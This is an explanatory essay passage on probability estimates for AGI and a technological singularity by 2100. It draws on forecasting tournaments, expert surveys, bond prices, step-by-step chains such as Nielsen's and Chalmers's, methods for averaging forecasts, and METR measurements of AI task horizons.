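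The same wave contains one of the few forecasts of something close to a singularity in Vinge's sense. Panelists forecast where AI's effect on society by 2040 would fall on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance, while superforecasters gave them 23 and 8.5 percent. The superforecasters' average level had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice the increase among experts.

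A roughly 10 percent chance that a change as large as the rise of humans will happen within 14 years is far higher than the panel's growth forecasts would suggest. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about growth in 2050 under a scenario of rapid AI progress, like the one that Karger and colleagues described to economists. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even in this scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5 percent in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more.

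Part of the explanation is that the figures on Silver's scale are averages, so a few people who are nearly certain of an enormous change can raise them a lot but would hardly affect a median. AI could also transform politics, science or daily life more than it raises measured output. But nobody has defined how an observer would tell level 9 from level 10, so the growth forecasts are easier to check.

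### Metaculus

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. Forecasters compete mostly for points and reputation. Two long-running Metaculus questions define AI by tests that a single system must pass.

To count as "weakly general" AI, a system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. To count as a "general AI system", it must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs at the level of a job interview, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Neither definition requires the system to replace workers or raise economic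 growth.

Over about 12 months to late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved almost 16 months later, from 2 May 2027 to 23 August 2028. The median on the site's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved only three months later, from July 2032 to October 2032. It had reached June 2033 in October 2025.

In October 2022, the median was 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the harder milestone. The first median is now back at 2028, and the second is about eight years earlier than it was. The delay for weakly general AI may have little to do with AI systems' abilities, since the question can't resolve until someone shows that one system passes all four tests, and few laboratories have a reason to run the test that involves playing an old video game.

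In the August 2025 community forecast for a general AI system, 25 percent of the probability fell after December 2041 and only 1.4 percent after 2199. The community's probability for such a system by 2100 was therefore above 75 percent, and probably well above it. This is higher than most estimates in the XPT or LEAP, partly because the definition is easier to meet and perhaps also because people interested in AI choose to answer. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had an expected date in 2036. This date is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival makes it later than the median.

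### How the forecasters did

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had definite answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
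| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected more from technology, which would explain why they were closer on AI but further off on carbon removal.

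The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For growth by 2100, forecasters can't just extend the trend, because they disagree about which trend to use.

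LEAP's panelists have made similar errors. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it sounds.

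METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes 80 percent of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened, and in spring 2026 the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

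Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In the predictions about 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast was about right on tests of mathematics and AI research, close on two others, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. They were predicting only a year ahead, while the tournament's forecasters had predicted almost three years ahead, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

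The Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, but this check did not cover AGI. To estimate how much the AI results should matter for AGI, we can multiply the four probabilities in each column of the table. The results are then about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. However, the four results are not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. If we count them as a single surprise, they are roughly 3 times more likely under the experts' forecasts.

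Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then put about three-quarters of her trust in the AI experts. Her probability that Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists rises from 5 to 7 percent by 2030, but only from 81 to 84 percent by 2100. Her probability of growth above 15 percent in some year by 2100 rises from 4 to 4.5 percent, using the answers from after the tournament.

This probably understates the correction for early dates, since both groups were too low and an estimate higher than either group's might be reasonable. For 2100, however, the experts already give 87 percent, and most of the remaining doubt is about things a mathematics test can't measure, such as whether governments will stop the research. The forecasters' errors on benchmarks are good evidence that AI will progress faster than they expected in 2022, but much weaker evidence that the economy will then grow explosively.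 A system can win a gold medal in mathematics without removing any of the bottlenecks that economists worry about.

### What bond prices imply

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer what investors, who have money at stake, expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to have killed everyone by then. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Long-term real rates were only between 1 and 2 percent, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI of either kind within about 30 years. The inference doesn't extend further because the longest inflation-protected US government bonds mature after 30 years. A bond bought today will mature around 2056, so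 we can learn almost nothing from its price about the remaining 44 years of the century. The main reply is that investors may be wrong or may never have considered the question. A few well-informed traders can't easily correct the price, since those who correctly predicted extinction couldn't collect afterwards, and any of them might have to bet against long-term bonds for years before others agreed.

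Low interest rates also can't rule out a modest probability of transformative AI. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that a bond's single payment in 30 years will be worthless to them, because they will be either extremely rich or dead. They should pay about 10 percent less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points a year. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or saving can hide an effect of that size. A 50 percent chance would halve the price and raise the yield by about 2.3 points, so the low rates of 2023 are some evidence that investors put the chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s below 50 percent.

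## From human-level AI to a singularity

Bond prices reflect how investors expect AI to affect their wealth and lives, whereas most of the researchers and forecasters in the surveys and tournaments predicted only when machines will match people. In 2011, Michael Nielsen showed how to include the steps from human-level AI to a singularity in an estimate.

### Nielsen's calculation

Nielsen asked about the next hundred years, which is close enough to 2100 for figures this rough. The three steps into which he had divided Vinge's idea are human-level AI (A), its rapid self-improvement (B) and the resulting transformation of the world (C). If C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, then

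p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

The vertical bar means "given", so p(B|A) is the probability of rapid self-improvement once human-level AI exists. If 50 of 100 possible futures contain human-level AI, and rapid self-improvement follows in 40 percent of those, 20 futures are left. If half of those 20 lead to a transformed world, 10 of the original 100 futures contain a singularity, so its probability is 10 percent.

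In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen looked for the range of values that a reasonable person could defend at each step, rather than arguing for particular ones. He then looked for a narrower range that a moderate person might choose.

| Step | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
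| Transformed world, given rapid self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| **Singularity (product)** | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen justified the limits by pointing to people's overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1 percent chance would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and he doubted anyone had one. Someone who gives it 99 percent ignores undiscovered obstacles and a chance of at least a few percent that civilisation will suffer a major setback. He made the last range narrower, but still left room for sceptics who think superintelligent machines would take no interest in us, or that a lack of theoretical discoveries isn't what holds civilisation back.

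An estimate of 0.2 percent requires the lowest defensible value at every step, and 73 percent requires the highest. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three values are independent, the mean of their product is the product of the midpoints, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 14 percent. The moderate ranges have the same midpoints and so give the same mean. The probability that all three values fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand.

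A person's three estimates are probably not independent, since someone who thinks intelligence is hard to build may also think it is hard to improve. If each person's estimates fell at the same relative point in all three ranges, the mean would rise to 21 percent. Both figures are averages of the opinions Nielsen considers reasonable, so they are only as reliable as his ranges.

### How many steps to count

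The first reader to comment on the essay objected that Nielsen had given every step nearly the same range, so the number of steps determined the answer. The objection has some merit, because if he had applied his range of 0.1 to 0.9 directly to the singularity, he would have got 10 to 90 percent.

Another anonymous reader proposed an extra step between B and C, that superintelligent machines will care about the physical world rather than withdraw into virtual worlds of their own. If each of the two resulting steps has a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, their product is between 0.04 and 0.81, and the lowest estimate for a singularity falls by a factor of five. Nielsen replied that the extra step changes nothing, because p(C|B) equals the product of its parts however anyone divides it.

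He was right about the mathematics, but the reader was objecting to the ranges. If human-level AI has at least a 0.1 chance and consists of three equally likely smaller steps, each of those steps must have at least a 0.46 chance. A lower limit of 0.1 may therefore be reasonable for a large step and much too low for a small one, and we can't infer a step's size from our uncertainty about it.

The same reader divided the path into at least seven steps. For instance, someone has to invent the right software, someone has to build powerful enough hardware, and someone with access to both needs permission and a reason to combine them. With seven steps, the chance of a singularity is below 1 percent if each has a probability of 0.5, and one in ten million if each has a probability of 0.1. Nielsen tested this by multiplying the probabilities of a few neighbouring steps. The result implied that if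 people designed a working AI, there was a 99 percent chance they would never get it running. He thought nobody could reasonably believe that, so the individual probabilities had to be too low.

This is a useful check on any long chain, including Nielsen's. His lowest values for the last two steps imply only a 2 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to a transformed world, and a sceptic who uses them should be willing to defend that figure directly.

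### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a total that is far too low. Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In one of Yudkowsky's examples, from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, but he won the nomination.

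The error often comes from estimating a later stage without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a key is equally likely to open every door in a building or none of them. The chance that it opens three doors is one half, not one eighth, because if it opens the first, it will open the others. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know to assume the earlier successes adjust their later estimates too little when they only imagine those successes. In Nielsen's chain, someone who gives human-level AI a low chance because she doubts that machines can reason should not count the same doubt against self-improvement, because the estimate for that step assumes that machines have already reached human level and so can reason.

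Yudkowsky also warns that people overlook other routes to the same event and prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so a sceptic can lower the overall probability just by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he could see only one plausible way for cryonics to work. He admitted that his first version had included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they had a 75 percent chance of ruining the plan. But he thinks that going through the stages protects forecasters from the optimism that misled Kahneman's committee. He adds that businesses successfully predict how many people will become customers by estimating the share who pass each stage.

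That comparison supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports Nielsen's figures. A business can count the people who pass each stage, but nobody has a record of human-level AIs that did or didn't go on to improve themselves.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. If an event has ten independent routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. A forecaster who finds 2 percent uncomfortably low and gives each route 10 percent instead gets 65 percent.

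### Routes that skip a step

Nielsen's formula holds only if a singularity requires rapid self-improvement. One of his readers doubted that it does, arguing that human-level software could transform the world without ever becoming smarter than people, because anyone could copy a trained software worker immediately and run the copies faster. Hanson's forecasts rely on effects like these. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable, but he defined C as people ceasing to be the most intelligent beings on Earth.

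A looser definition of C also includes futures in which human-level AI transforms the world without rapidly improving itself. At Nielsen's midpoints, half of all futures contain human-level AI, and half of those have no rapid self-improvement. If a fifth of these still lead to a transformed world, the total rises by 5 percentage points, from 14 to 19 percent. Chalmers mentions another route, in which a system well below human level is good enough at improving itself to start the process.

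### Whether moderate ranges are evidence

One reader worried that Nielsen's method would give a sizable probability to any claim that nobody can disprove, such as Bertrand Russell's teapot in space. Nielsen answered that we know enough to dismiss a teapot orbiting Saturn, because few spacecraft have gone there and engineers would have noticed the extra weight. Another reader argued that ignorance should widen the range of probabilities, perhaps from one in a billion to almost certain.

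Nielsen wanted to test the claim that the singularity is nonsense. That claim implies a very low probability, and Nielsen is right to ask for a reason. But not knowing how the brain works doesn't make 0.1 a better estimate than 0.01. To choose between them, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as the record of AI research or of economic growth.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers set out a similar chain in 2010, but as an argument whose premises critics could attack one at a time. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a ban, and a lack of interest.

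He supports the second premise by arguing that engineers will probably build human-level AI with a method they can extend. If they use machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. Brain simulation is less promising in this respect, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But he expects simulated brains to help engineers find a method they can extend.

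The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent. Since both sequences begin with the same 10 percent, a first success at self-improvement would not show which one was under way.

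Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds proportionality plausible. He argues that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing important. But one exceptional designer is little evidence for a rule that has to hold over dozens of generations of machines. Roodman's estimate from American data also suggests steep diminishing returns, although it describes human research across a whole economy.

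Even if machines become vastly better at one thing, such as programming, they may not improve much at science or at solving social problems. This obstacle lies between B and C in Nielsen's chain. Chalmers expects enough abilities to improve together for the result to be interesting. He thinks that if anything stops a singularity, it will most likely be people or machines choosing not to build the next system or preventing others from building it. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

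His probability of somewhere over one-half covers only human-level AI before 2100, and he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. He gave no probabilities for the later steps. Starting from one-half and assigning a probability of 0.8 to each later step and to the absence of defeaters gives about 26 percent for superintelligence, before allowing for the time those steps take.

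### What researchers expect after human-level AI

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence. Respondents were to assume that human-level machines exist at some point, and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median estimates were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. The most cited AI authors gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent.

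High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can do every task. AI Impacts asked survey respondents how soon after that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that this would happen within two years. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that it would happen within thirty years. AI Impacts counted machines as vastly better even if they were only vastly cheaper, so some of that 60 percent may not involve superintelligence.

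Another question concerned an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, more than half of those who answered gave it at least roughly even odds.

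The 2022 respondents also gave a median 80 percent chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within thirty years of HLMI. This is hard to reconcile with their date of 2164 for machines able to do every occupation. If technology were improving ten times as fast by 2090, thirty years after their date for HLMI, the 74 years of progress otherwise expected by 2164 would take about seven. AI Impacts gave different questions to different people, which may explain part of the conflict, but many respondents probably didn't consider how their forecast for one event should affect the others.

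The Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that few researchers expect the whole sequence to happen at once. Playtech reports that 6 percent said superintelligence already exists, compared with 22 percent who said AGI does.

The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini models to write and test programs, had made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by only 1 percent. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. They were working on open-source software with tools that are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about present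 systems, but it shows that self-reported gains can be wrong. In the Cybernews poll, 26 percent of researchers said that AI can already help to create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who disagreed about whether such a process could lead to an intelligence explosion. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who help to build these systems, take the possibility seriously enough to have co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that nobody knows what will happen when AI supplies far more research talent than there are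 computers for it to use. Progress might stall for lack of computation, or it might become extremely fast.

### A product with current figures

For a current value of p(A), we can use the 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100 that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in spring 2026, which is close to what AI Impacts' latest survey implies for HLMI. For p(B|A), the nearest survey answer is the 60 percent chance of vastly better machines within thirty years. No survey described here supplies p(C|B), so the midpoint of Nielsen's range, 0.55, has to serve. The product is

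0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.26

This estimate combines medians from different groups, who were considering slightly different events. It also allows thirty years for the second step even if AGI arrives in 2095. The panel's dates imply about a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2065 and another 20 percent between then and 2100. Suppose the chance of vastly better machines rises to 10 percent two years after AGI and to 60 percent after thirty, and then stays there. AGI that arrives after 2065 would then have, on average, about a 37 percent chance of leading to such machines by 2100. This lowers the product of the first two factors from 48 to 43 percent, and the chance of a singularity from 26 to 24 percent.

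The last factor matters much more. The result is 9 percent with Nielsen's lowest value for it, 0.2, and 39 percent with his highest, 0.9. A forecaster who thinks AGI could transform the world without vastly better machines should add the probability of that happening. If it happened in a fifth of the futures that contain AGI but no such machines, the 24 percent would rise to about 31 percent.

The 2022 survey also allows a shorter calculation. If a tenfold speed-up in technological progress counts as a singularity, multiplying the 80 percent for AGI by the 80 percent for the speed-up gives 64 percent, or about 58 percent after a similar allowance for late arrivals. Such a speed-up would probably satisfy Hanson's definition, but it could happen without bringing the end of the human era that Vinge predicted.

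## How far the method determines the answer

The estimates of 24 percent for a singularity and 58 percent for a tenfold speed-up in technology both start from an 80 percent chance of AGI. They differ mainly because they are for different events. Several other choices can change an estimate just as much without any new evidence. The table lists the main estimates, some of which were calculated from an author's method rather than published by the author.

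| Method | Author and year | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two past transformations, by calendar years | Arithmetic from Davidson, 2021 | Another transformation of work and society | 2026 to 2100 | 1.5% |
| The same, by technological progress | Arithmetic from Davidson, 2021 | The same | 2026 to 2100 | 44 to 85% |
| Years of research without success, several clocks | Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 2020 to 2100 | 20% (5 to 35%) |
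| The same, calendar years only | Arithmetic from Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 2026 to 2100 | 17% |
| Past growth modes | Arithmetic from Erdil, 2022 | A much faster growth mode, from any cause | 2026 to 2100 | 23% |
| One accelerating curve | Roodman, 2020 | Infinite output | Median 2047 | Nearly 100%, if the equation holds |
| Growth models and AI forecasts | Davidson, 2021 | Growth above 30% a year | By 2100 | 30% |
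| Survey of economists | Christensen and colleagues, 2018 | Growth above 30% a year | By 2100 | Below 1% (implied) |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | By 2100 | About 80% |
| The same | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | By 2100 | Just over 50% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2100 | 75% |
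| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Growth above 15% in some year | By 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | By 2100 | 80% |
| Philosophical argument | Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | By 2100 | Over 50% |
| Chain of steps | Nielsen, 2011 | Singularity | About 100 years | 0.2 to 73% |
| Chain of steps with survey answers | Arithmetic, 2026 | Singularity | 2026 to 2100 | 24% |

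Most of the probability estimates above 50 percent are for what machines will be able to do, while two of the three lowest are for economic growth.

### Changing one choice at a time

We can see how much a choice matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Odds measure the resulting change better than percentage points do, since going from 1 to 10 percent is a much bigger change of mind than going from 41 to 50. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 percent means odds of 0.25 (one to four) and 80 percent means odds of 4. The last column below gives the higher odds divided by the lower.

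| Choice | Kept the same | Chance by 2100 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock: calendar years or technological progress | Two past transformations | 1.5%, or 44 to 85% | 50 to 370 |
| Event: growth above 15% in some year, or AGI | Superforecasters in 2022 | 3% or 75% | About 95 |
| Wording: give a probability for a year, or a year for a probability | AI researchers in 2023, on every occupation | 17% or 59% | 7 |
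| Reference class: lowest or highest limit from Davidson's four classes | Calendar-year rule, from the end of 2026 | 6.5% or 30% | 6 |
| People: superforecasters or all experts | Growth above 15% in some year | 3% or 10% | 3.6 |
| Shape of the prior: Pareto or exponential | Erdil's two completed eras | 8% or 23% | 3.5 |

The choice of clock affects the estimate most only because the record of transformations goes back 10,000 years, and most of those years saw very little technological progress. For AGI, using Davidson's other clocks barely changed the estimate.

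The same people gave both answers, which differ because the ques­tions were about different events. They could consistently expect machines to match humans without expecting the economy to grow much faster.

The effect of wording is more troubling. The odds differ by a factor of 7 depending on whether researchers name a year or a probability, a choice that has no bearing on what will happen. A survey can hardly settle a disagreement smaller than the difference caused by its wording. (The 59 percent figure is interpolated between the median answers of 50 percent by 2093 and 90 percent by 2123.)

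The choice of reference class would affect the answer much more if forecasters could use any class they liked. Davidson's four classes contain only things that people have done or were seriously trying to do. Suppose taw's class of beliefs in a coming new world has 1,000 members, all false. Laplace's rule would then give the next belief a 1 in 1,002 chance of being true. The 44 percent estimate from past transformations corresponds to odds almost 800 times higher.

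Whose estimate is used may also matter more than the table suggests. Davidson's estimate for explosive growth is 30 percent, which is over 40 times the odds of the 1 percent used as the upper limit for economists. But nobody asked the economists about explosive growth, so part of that difference may come from the different questions.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to take an outside view at all. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared five models of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. The three outside-view models gave probabilities of 15, 20 and 21 percent by 2100. Two were Davidson's calculation and Erdil's growth modes model. The third estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes new ones will keep coming at the rate seen since 1945. Of the two inside-view models, Cotra's forecast of affordable computation gave 78 percent, and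 a forecast of when people will be able to simulate a brain gave 88 percent.

Epoch AI also collected five forecasts based on judgement rather than an explicit model, which ranged from 67 to 97 percent by 2100. It suspected that most of these people were reasoning from recent progress in AI. If so, the AI researchers and forecasters who give about 80 percent today probably also took an inside view, and anyone who adopts their figure because they are experts is relying on that view indirectly.

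### Averaging the estimates

A forecaster can average the results of several methods instead of choosing one, but must still choose how to average them. Four illustrative figures from the table are 1 percent (economists on explosive growth), 17 percent (years of research without success), 23 percent (growth modes) and 75 percent (superforecasters on AGI). Their arithmetic mean is 29 percent.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The four odds are 0.0101, 0.205, 0.299 and 3. Their product is about 0.00185, and the fourth root of that is 0.21. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 17 percent.

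The two methods suit different situations. If exactly one of four models is correct, and each is equally likely to be, then the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, because there is a one in four chance that the model giving 1 percent is correct, a one in four chance that the model giving 17 percent is correct, and so on. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this kind of averaging with the example of someone who has heard from two experts and doesn't know which to trust.

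The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has already weighed all the considerations. As with the survey answers, it gives extreme estimates more influence. This helps if a forecaster with a very low estimate knows something the others don't, but not if she is overconfident. Geometric averages have tended to be more accurate on short-range questions about politics, but nobody can run the same test on questions about 2100.

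For the singularity, the arithmetic mean seems better for combining models, since Davidson's and Erdil's make conflicting assumptions about what we can learn from the past. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasts by people who have read one another's arguments.

Neither average means much, because the four figures are for three different events. To make them comparable, we can convert each into a rough chance of explosive growth caused by AI. The economists' figure stays at 1 percent. Multiplying the two AGI figures by 0.6, Davidson's chance that advanced AI would cause such growth, gives 10 and 45 percent. Multiplying the 23 percent figure by 0.65, Erdil's share for AI, gives 15 percent. The arithmetic mean is now 18 percent and the geometric mean 10 percent. The conversion lowered the arithmetic mean about as much as switching to the geometric mean had.

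The estimate also depends on how much weight each model gets. Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each of the five models, and the combined weights gave a 54 percent probability by 2100. One respondent put half of the weight on Davidson's calculation, while another put only 8 percent on it and 83 percent on Cotra's. Applied to the published figures, the first respondent's weights give about 46 percent and the second's about 69 percent.

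### Using dozens of reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff developed a procedure for someone who has many reference classes and no decisive reason to prefer one. He applied it to the risk that superhuman AI would cause human extinction or take over human resources, not to the probability of a singularity.

He began by collecting classes of loosely similar cases, including the arrival of newly intelligent species, known threats such as asteroids, earlier inventions that seemed dangerous, and defects in ordinary products such as cars and medicines. For each class, he made several estimates of how often the bad outcome occurred and, where possible, converted them into a risk over ten years, fifty years, and per event.

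He then weighted the estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that nearly repeated one another and sometimes more to comparisons that seemed especially good. He gave the most weight to newly intelligent species. The geometric mean fails on estimates of exactly zero or 100 percent, so when calculating it he replaced each of those with the next most extreme value (winsorising). He reported the lowest and highest estimates alongside the weighted arithmetic and geometric means.

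For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean was 3.75 percent and the geometric mean was 0.03 percent. Both means use the same classes and cases, so the choice of mean alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold. The gap is so large because some estimates, such as those for asteroids, are tiny.

The definition of a single class can matter even more. "Intelligent species" could reasonably mean humans, great apes or primates. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives a 50 percent risk. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven species of great ape have driven nothing to extinction, so averaging over all eight gives 6 percent. Averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

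He calls the work rough, and it contains at least one mistake. His figures for the share of the economy that AI will control range from 34 to 69 percent, but he reports their arithmetic mean as 30.5 percent, and a mean can't be lower than every figure in it. The results are therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to the risk.

Freitas-Groff responded to the objection that such exercises end in reference class tennis. He argued that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results gives a sense of what is reasonable. A forecaster can also see which classes she has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. His high figures for extinction depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. Apart from views borrowed from experts, an outside view of the singularity reaches 50 percent only by measuring history in technological progress or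 by extending a smooth growth curve. A forecaster who rejects both methods has to get the rest of her confidence from evidence about AI.

### How much evidence it takes

Odds make that last step easy to calculate. If a forecaster learns something new, her odds change according to the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. In the first section's pond example, an hour without a bite has a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers even odds to a probability of one third.

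Erdil used this rule in his 2022 essay for Metaculus. His growth-mode model gave a 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings of world output, or about forty years. Those odds are 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16, and raising them to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of about 6. Someone who gives even odds must therefore think the world we see is about six times as likely if a transition is coming within two doublings as otherwise.

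In 2022, Erdil thought the evidence fell far short of that. He wrote that most of it came from extrapolations in which a large enough model, trained for long enough, matches human performance and then transforms the economy. He thought too much could be wrong with such extrapolations to justify moving far from the prior.

### What AI systems added by late 2026

AI has improved a great deal since then. One widely used measure is the time horizon, here the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizons of leading systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. On METR's older set of tasks, they had doubled every 165 days, or grown less than fivefold a year, so the measured rate depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

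A long time horizon doesn't mean a system can do a person's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are clearly specified, mostly in software, and have results that a program can check. The human times used for comparison also come from people new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

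In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new assessment that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

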